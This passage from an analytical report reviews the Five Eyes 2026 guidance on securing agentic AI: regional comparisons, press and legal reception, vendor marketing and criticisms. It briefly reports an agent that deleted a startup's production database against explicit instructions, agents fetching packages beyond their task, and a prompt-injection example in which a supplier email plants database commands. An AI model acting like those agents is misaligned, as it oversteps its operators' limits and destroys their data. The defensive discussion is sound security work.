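| Sharing information about attacks | Reports to government and affected parties in October, including when there was no attacker | Extended |
| Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | Autonomy that matches the organisation's tolerance for risk, in August | Relaxed |

Only the last row shows a real change of direction. In August, NCSC-UK recognised that some agents have access to live systems and make decisions with little or no human involvement. It asked organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept, then choose controls to match. Its guidance includes a category for agents that work "out of the loop", with no human review, but still recommends human oversight for higher-risk uses.

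The August advice differs partly because it is for people who have already decided to build highly autonomous agents. Telling them to stick to harmless tasks would be of little use. But the August advice also supports reading the May limit as a starting point, as the Australian Signals Directorate did in its July statement. NCSC-UK has not withdrawn the May guidance, so British organisations now have differing advice on the same question. A cautious organisation can follow the May limit by default and use the August advice when it has a good reason to go further.

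The formal guidance that should settle this had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. NCSC-UK said in August that it was working on it with partners, which may mean another joint document. Its latest post on AI, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, is about attackers. The August advice therefore remains the most specific British guidance on running agents, though NCSC-UK expects to replace it.

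### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, more than three months before the Five Eyes guidance. The framework, which is also voluntary, recommends that organisations assess and limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly.

The two documents give much of the same advice, including limiting an agent's tools and data, testing it before use and requiring human approval at important points. The Five Eyes guidance is considerably more useful to a security engineer, especially on credentials and attacks that pass from one agent to another.

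Singapore's framework covers the people who use and oversee agents better than the Five Eyes guidance does. It warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right, which it treats as an obstacle to meaningful human oversight. The Five Eyes guidance recommends human approval but does not address this problem. Singapore's framework also gives users a larger role, with information about what an agent can do and training for staff who work with it.

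The difference reflects the publishers' roles. Singapore's authority promotes and regulates the digital economy, so its framework starts with how a business can use agents responsibly. The six cybersecurity agencies start with what an attacker or a faulty agent could damage. A company could sensibly use Singapore's framework to choose a task and prepare its staff, and the Five Eyes guidance to set up the agent's accounts and network.

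## How industry, lawyers and the press received it

Most of what people outside government published about the May guidance describes it rather than assessing it. Trade reporters and law firms summarised the risks and picked out some of the practices. Consultants and security vendors connected the practices to their own products. The tone was mostly favourable, but much of the praise came from people who sell security or legal services and benefit when organisations worry about agents.

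### Headlines and the text

Some coverage mainly described the guidance. Cybersecurity Dive quoted the main passages, including the one limiting agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, with little comment. ASIS International's *Security Agencies Issue Guidance on Safely Implementing Agentic AI Capabilities* says businesses that want to use agents should "do so carefully". *CISA, Partners Offer Agentic AI Adoption Guidance*, on the trade site Manufacturing.net, briefly lists the main recommendations.

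Other outlets presented the document as a warning. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* reduced it to the advice to use agents only "where strictly necessary". The Register's headline was *Five Eyes spook shops warn agentic is too wonky for rapid rollout*, and Daily Security Review's *Five Intelligence Agencies Agree* included "Slow Down Your AI Agents" in its full headline. Libatique's *Five Eyes warning*, written for an insurance audience, told readers not to give agents "the keys to sensitive data".

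| Claim | What the agencies wrote | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Too wonky for rapid rollout (The Register) | Deploy agents incrementally and assume they may behave unexpectedly | Good, apart from the tone |
| Slow down your agents (Daily Security Review) | The same passage | Fair, but there were six agencies |
| Keep agents away from the keys to sensitive data (Libatique) | Never grant broad access, especially to sensitive data | Good |
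| Use agents only where strictly necessary (ITPro) | Consider other solutions for repetitive tasks where possible | Poor |

ITPro's version is much stricter than the original. A company that could book its meeting rooms by hand would fail ITPro's test because it doesn't strictly need an agent, but the agencies would only ask it to consider the alternatives first. ITPro also misquotes the advice to make each agent a "distinct principal" as a "distinct principle". A principal is something a computer system can identify and give permissions to, so the misprint obscures what the advice means.

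According to CyberScoop, the agencies warned that organisations already use agents in infrastructure and defence "with insufficient safeguards". The agencies don't assess the safeguards already in place.

The guidance is a warning about how organisations use agents, but some of the coverage presented it as a warning against using them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say agents have "powerful automation benefits", and their longest chapter covers building and running them. NCSC-UK's blog post, as reprinted by New Business, encourages "responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption". The alarmed headlines have some basis, since the agencies put containing risk ahead of efficiency until standards mature, and they don't estimate when that will be.

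The June statement from the agencies' leaders produced nearly the opposite headline in The American Conservative, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026). The statement was mainly about attackers who use AI, but anyone who read only the headlines could conclude that the agencies had changed their minds in under eight weeks.

Writers also supplied real cases, which the guidance lacks. ITPro mentions an AI agent that wiped the production database of PocketOS, a startup, in nine seconds. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes what seems to be the same case, in which the agent had explicit instructions not to run destructive commands. The example appears in the middle of the firm's summary of the guidance, so a reader could easily think it came from the agencies.

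### What lawyers expect from a voluntary document

The law firms agree that the guidance isn't binding but differ in how much legal effect they expect it to have. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) summarises the advice and makes no prediction. According to Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the guidance "may influence" what regulators expect and may shape industry standards. Polsinelli made the strongest prediction. In the key takeaways of National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026), it wrote that signals in the guidance "will shape" duties of care and legal obligations, though the body of the article says only that such signals "could" establish them.

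The guidance could plausibly matter in court, although Polsinelli, writing six days after publication, cited no case in which a court had relied on it. For example, a thief might copy an agent's permanent key to a company's payment system and steal a customer's money. If the customer sued for negligence, the court would ask whether the company had taken as much care as a reasonable business would have in its position.

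The customer's lawyer could use the guidance as evidence that the danger was well known and had a remedy, since six government agencies had recommended credentials that expire. The company could reply that the advice is voluntary, sets no durations and is not yet common practice among similar businesses. A court could reasonably accept either argument. The guidance's disclaimer doesn't stop a court from considering what the agencies recommended.

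The low-risk rule could count against a company sued over an agent that handled large payments, because the company would have gone against the agencies' plainest advice. But the agencies also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, so the company could defend itself by showing that it had those controls in place.

Companies can make a voluntary practice binding more directly by writing it into their contracts. In February, Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warned that many technology agreements make the customer responsible for legal compliance, even though the supplier largely controls how the agent behaves. It found that standard agreements had "barely evolved" to deal with this.

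Mayer Brown suggests that companies consider the guidance when managing risk through contracts, but doesn't propose wording. A clause requiring a vendor to "comply with the guidance" would be a poor choice, because only the customer can carry out some of the 108 practices, and words such as "robust" and "strong" could lead to disputes over what the vendor promised. The customer would do better to copy a few specific practices into the contract, such as logging every tool call and preventing the agent from changing its own privileges.

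The law firm Crowell & Moring focuses on US government purchasing. It reports that the Department of Defense has signalled plans for mandatory cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys, and that Congress directed the department to draw on existing cybersecurity documents to the "maximum extent feasible". Since few US government documents cover agent security, the firm thinks the guidance "may well inform" the requirements. The reasoning is sound, but the department was still writing the rules.

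### Records that could help in a dispute

Crowell & Moring advises clients to build a "defensible record" showing that they considered and addressed the risks the agencies identified. It suggests using MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list for agents to analyse threats before deployment, then auditing tool use, messages between agents and chains of decisions. Polsinelli gives more traditional advice, recommending a technology inventory or network map, regular risk assessments, an incident response plan and a written security programme.

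A record like this is most useful where the company has decided not to follow a practice. For example, the company might record that it rejected signed commands for an agent that only books rooms, along with the reason, the date and the name of the person who decided. A record can also be used as evidence against the company. If a risk assessment in June mentions the permanent payment key and the key is still there in December, the document proves that the company knew about it. This is a good reason to replace the key, but it doesn't justify giving up written assessments.

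Crowell & Moring also points to a contract clause proposed for AI sold through the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for much of the US government. Contractors would have to preserve relevant logs and other evidence for at least 90 days from a security incident involving government data. If the 90 days run from the incident itself, the minimum may be too short. A contractor that discovered in mid-September that an intruder had got in on 1 June might already have deleted the evidence, because the 90 days would have passed. The clause would also be of little use if the agent had never logged its tool calls, a gap that the guidance's advice on what to log could help prevent.

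The firm wants companies to keep a central inventory of their agents, and cites a prediction by the research company Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 of them within two years. If someone spent ten minutes a year reviewing each agent's permissions, the work would take:

*150,000 × 10 minutes = 25,000 hours*

That would take about 14 people a full year. If Gartner is even roughly right, software will have to do most of the checking, while people review the agents with dangerous access.

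### Forrester's framework and security vendors

The research and advisory company Forrester used the guidance to promote AEGIS, its own framework of 39 controls in six domains for securing agents. In *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, Forrester claims that the two match "almost point for point". AEGIS's 39 controls can't correspond one to one with the guidance's 108 practices, but one control could cover several practices.

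Forrester gives three examples of how AEGIS matches the guidance. The agencies recommend human control points, and AEGIS has formal controls such as mandatory approval before an action with irreversible effects. For agents that pursue goals in unexpected ways, AEGIS has controls that classify an agent's intent, so that a security team can evaluate the agent's behaviour before and during use. Forrester's third example is that AEGIS calls for a governance board with members from security, IT, legal, privacy, compliance and the business. The agencies ask for clear accountability but never mention a board, so the board is Forrester's addition.

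Forrester also misreads the guidance in two places. It describes both documents as responses to existing security frameworks being "not sufficient" for agents. The agencies admit to gaps but advise managing agents within those frameworks. Forrester also quotes their warning that tests of agent security are unreliable, and calls it an admission that general guidance has limits. The warning is about tests, and a list of controls doesn't make them more reliable, so AEGIS can't fill that gap as Forrester suggests.

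The mapping could still save time for a company that already uses AEGIS, particularly since Forrester has also matched AEGIS's controls to NIST's AI framework, the EU AI Act and MITRE ATLAS. For everyone else, it is partly an advertisement, as it ends with an invitation for Forrester's clients to book a session about AEGIS.

Security vendors responded just as quickly. Palindrome Technologies' *Five Eyes-aligned guidance on securing agentic AI services* (2026) appeared on 6 May, five days after the guidance. Xage's *Before AI Agents Capture the Keys to the Enterprise* repeats the agencies' warning about broad access and presents the company's zero trust product as the way to act on it. The connection is fair, since the agencies recommend zero trust, but the guidance has no certification scheme and the agencies endorse no product in it. A buyer who sees "Five Eyes-aligned" on a product should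 ask which of the 108 practices it carries out and what the buyer still has to do.

### Criticisms of the guidance

Few named people have criticized the guidance in detail. The most substantial criticism comes from Steven Swift, managing director of the security company Suzu Labs. In an article for Information Security Buzz, he complained that NCSC-UK had listed "a bunch of legacy security best practices" instead of ones specific to agents.

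Swift was criticising NCSC-UK's blog post, and the criticism fits the post better than the joint document. Among other things, the joint document recommends ranking the sources of an agent's instructions, filtering for prompt injection and checking tool responses for unsafe commands, none of which would make sense for a mail server. Swift accepts that agents need the older practices too.

This reply doesn't answer all of the criticism. Swift argues that one of the most common mistakes is to trust what an LLM writes, when developers should treat it like text typed by a stranger. If an agent reads a supplier's email that contains planted instructions and then writes a database command, the command may be the attacker's, so a program should check it before the database runs it. Swift wants checks like this between steps as well as at the end, and wants the agent to stop if one fails.

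The agencies recommend controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, which covers much of this. But they say unusual behaviour should trigger "alerts or pauses", which allows an alert without a pause, the failure Swift describes. The guidance would be better if it specified which problems must stop an agent.

Rajeev Raghunarayan, who leads sales and marketing strategy at the security company Averlon, told Information Security Buzz that the guidance "gets the core issue right". Raghunarayan thought network access deserved as much attention as identity and permissions, because an agent that can't complete a task on its own may download packages or scripts to help. OpenAI's July incident supported the point. The guidance mentions both risks, but only briefly, and NCSC-UK's August advice on network access covered much of what was missing.

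Summaries of the guidance illustrate the complaint that it is too long to prioritise. Crowell & Moring listed 16 practices, four for each stage, but left out expiring credentials and filters for prompt injection. Mayer Brown's summary includes temporary credentials, so a manager who worked only from Crowell & Moring's list would miss a control that Mayer Brown thought important.

The agencies do sort the practices by audience. A company that buys a finished agent can start with the 60 practices for deployment and operation, and use the other 48 as questions for the vendor. Sixty is a lot for a small organisation, though. Forrester compares the guidance to Australia's Essential Eight, a set of basic security measures such as patching and multi-factor authentication, and expects similar adoption. But the guidance has no such short list, and eight measures are much easier to remember, budget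 for and check.

None of these commentators argues outright that the guidance is too cautious. Mayer Brown comes closest when it advises companies to weigh the recommendations against business priorities, the pace of innovation and their own tolerance for risk. This is reasonable advice for choosing between controls, but it is less convincing as a reason to skip basic ones, because a company that grants an agent too much access may also be risking its customers' money and data. Forrester praises the caution as "thoughtful" and "pragmatic" and contrasts it with Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast.

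Swift also says that the person an organisation names to answer for an agent can easily blame the AI when it fails. In practice, Swift says, that person need only appear to have responsible guardrails. The guidance has no inspections that would expose this, which raises the question of whether voluntary advice can work.

The best reply to critics is that the six agencies had few other options. They have no general power over private companies in the five countries, and mandatory rules could have kept today's immature methods in use for years. Regulators that already inspect companies are better placed to check whether the guardrails work, but this reply depends on them taking up the advice.

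### Evidence of use by December 2026

The clearest official references to the guidance come from the Australian Signals Directorate, which co-wrote it. On 27 May, the agency referred readers to the guidance in material about agents and attackers' use of AI (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). On 24 July, after the OpenAI incident, it urged organisations to review the guidance. These references will have helped people find the document, but they aren't independent evidence that anyone follows it.

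Financial regulators have been the most active on agents, and much of what they want is similar to what the guidance recommends. In Australia, the prudential regulator APRA wrote to banks, insurers and pension funds about AI on 30 April. Thomsons' *From awareness to action* lists APRA's expectations, including an inventory of AI uses, human involvement in high-risk decisions and auditors who can assess agents. APRA had also noticed that systems for managing identity and access hadn't adjusted to non-human users. All of this would fit in the guidance, but APRA's letter was sent before the guidance came out and refers to separate advice from the Australian Signals Directorate on advanced models.

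The similarity is therefore weak evidence of influence, because sensible people who think about agents tend to arrive at the same controls. The same caution applies to later publications:

- In October, a global financial watchdog called for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), which carried a Reuters story.
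- The US bank regulator OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, with sections on human control, suppliers and audit records.
- In Britain, FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations in November for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.
- Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* discusses how to control an agent's authority, but it is a research paper and expressly not the regulator's policy.

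The OCC framework probably matters most for enforcement, because examiners can ask a bank to show them its controls. That partly answers Swift's worry about guardrails that exist only for show, whether or not the OCC's staff drew on the guidance.

The advice may also have spread without being cited. In June and July, APRA and Australia's markets regulator, ASIC, held nine roundtables on advanced AI with more than 380 organisations, supported by the Australian Signals Directorate. Agents very likely came up. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that the Digital Transformation Agency added a section on agents to its existing AI standard instead of writing a separate one. The six agencies recommend this approach, though the Digital Transformation Agency may have chosen it for convenience.

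There is no clear public example of a company policy, signed contract or court decision that relies on the guidance. Companies rarely publish their security policies, so some may well use the guidance without saying so publicly. The law firms' statements about contracts, procurement and reasonable care are still predictions.

The surveys cited in coverage of the guidance don't show whether it has had any effect. Crowell & Moring cites a figure of only 13% of organisations believing they have adequate governance for their agents, and Polsinelli cites a Deloitte report in which 23% of companies were using agents. Both law firms wrote within three weeks of publication, too early for the figures to reflect the guidance, and neither describes the sample. ITPro reported in a headline that 88% of UK firms had an "agentic security incident" in the past year, attributing the figure to ServiceNow,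 which sells software for managing agents. Without the sample and a definition of an incident, that figure could include anything from a stolen database to a blocked email. A more useful survey would track how many agents at the same organisations had their own accounts, and how many used permanent keys, before and after May 2026.
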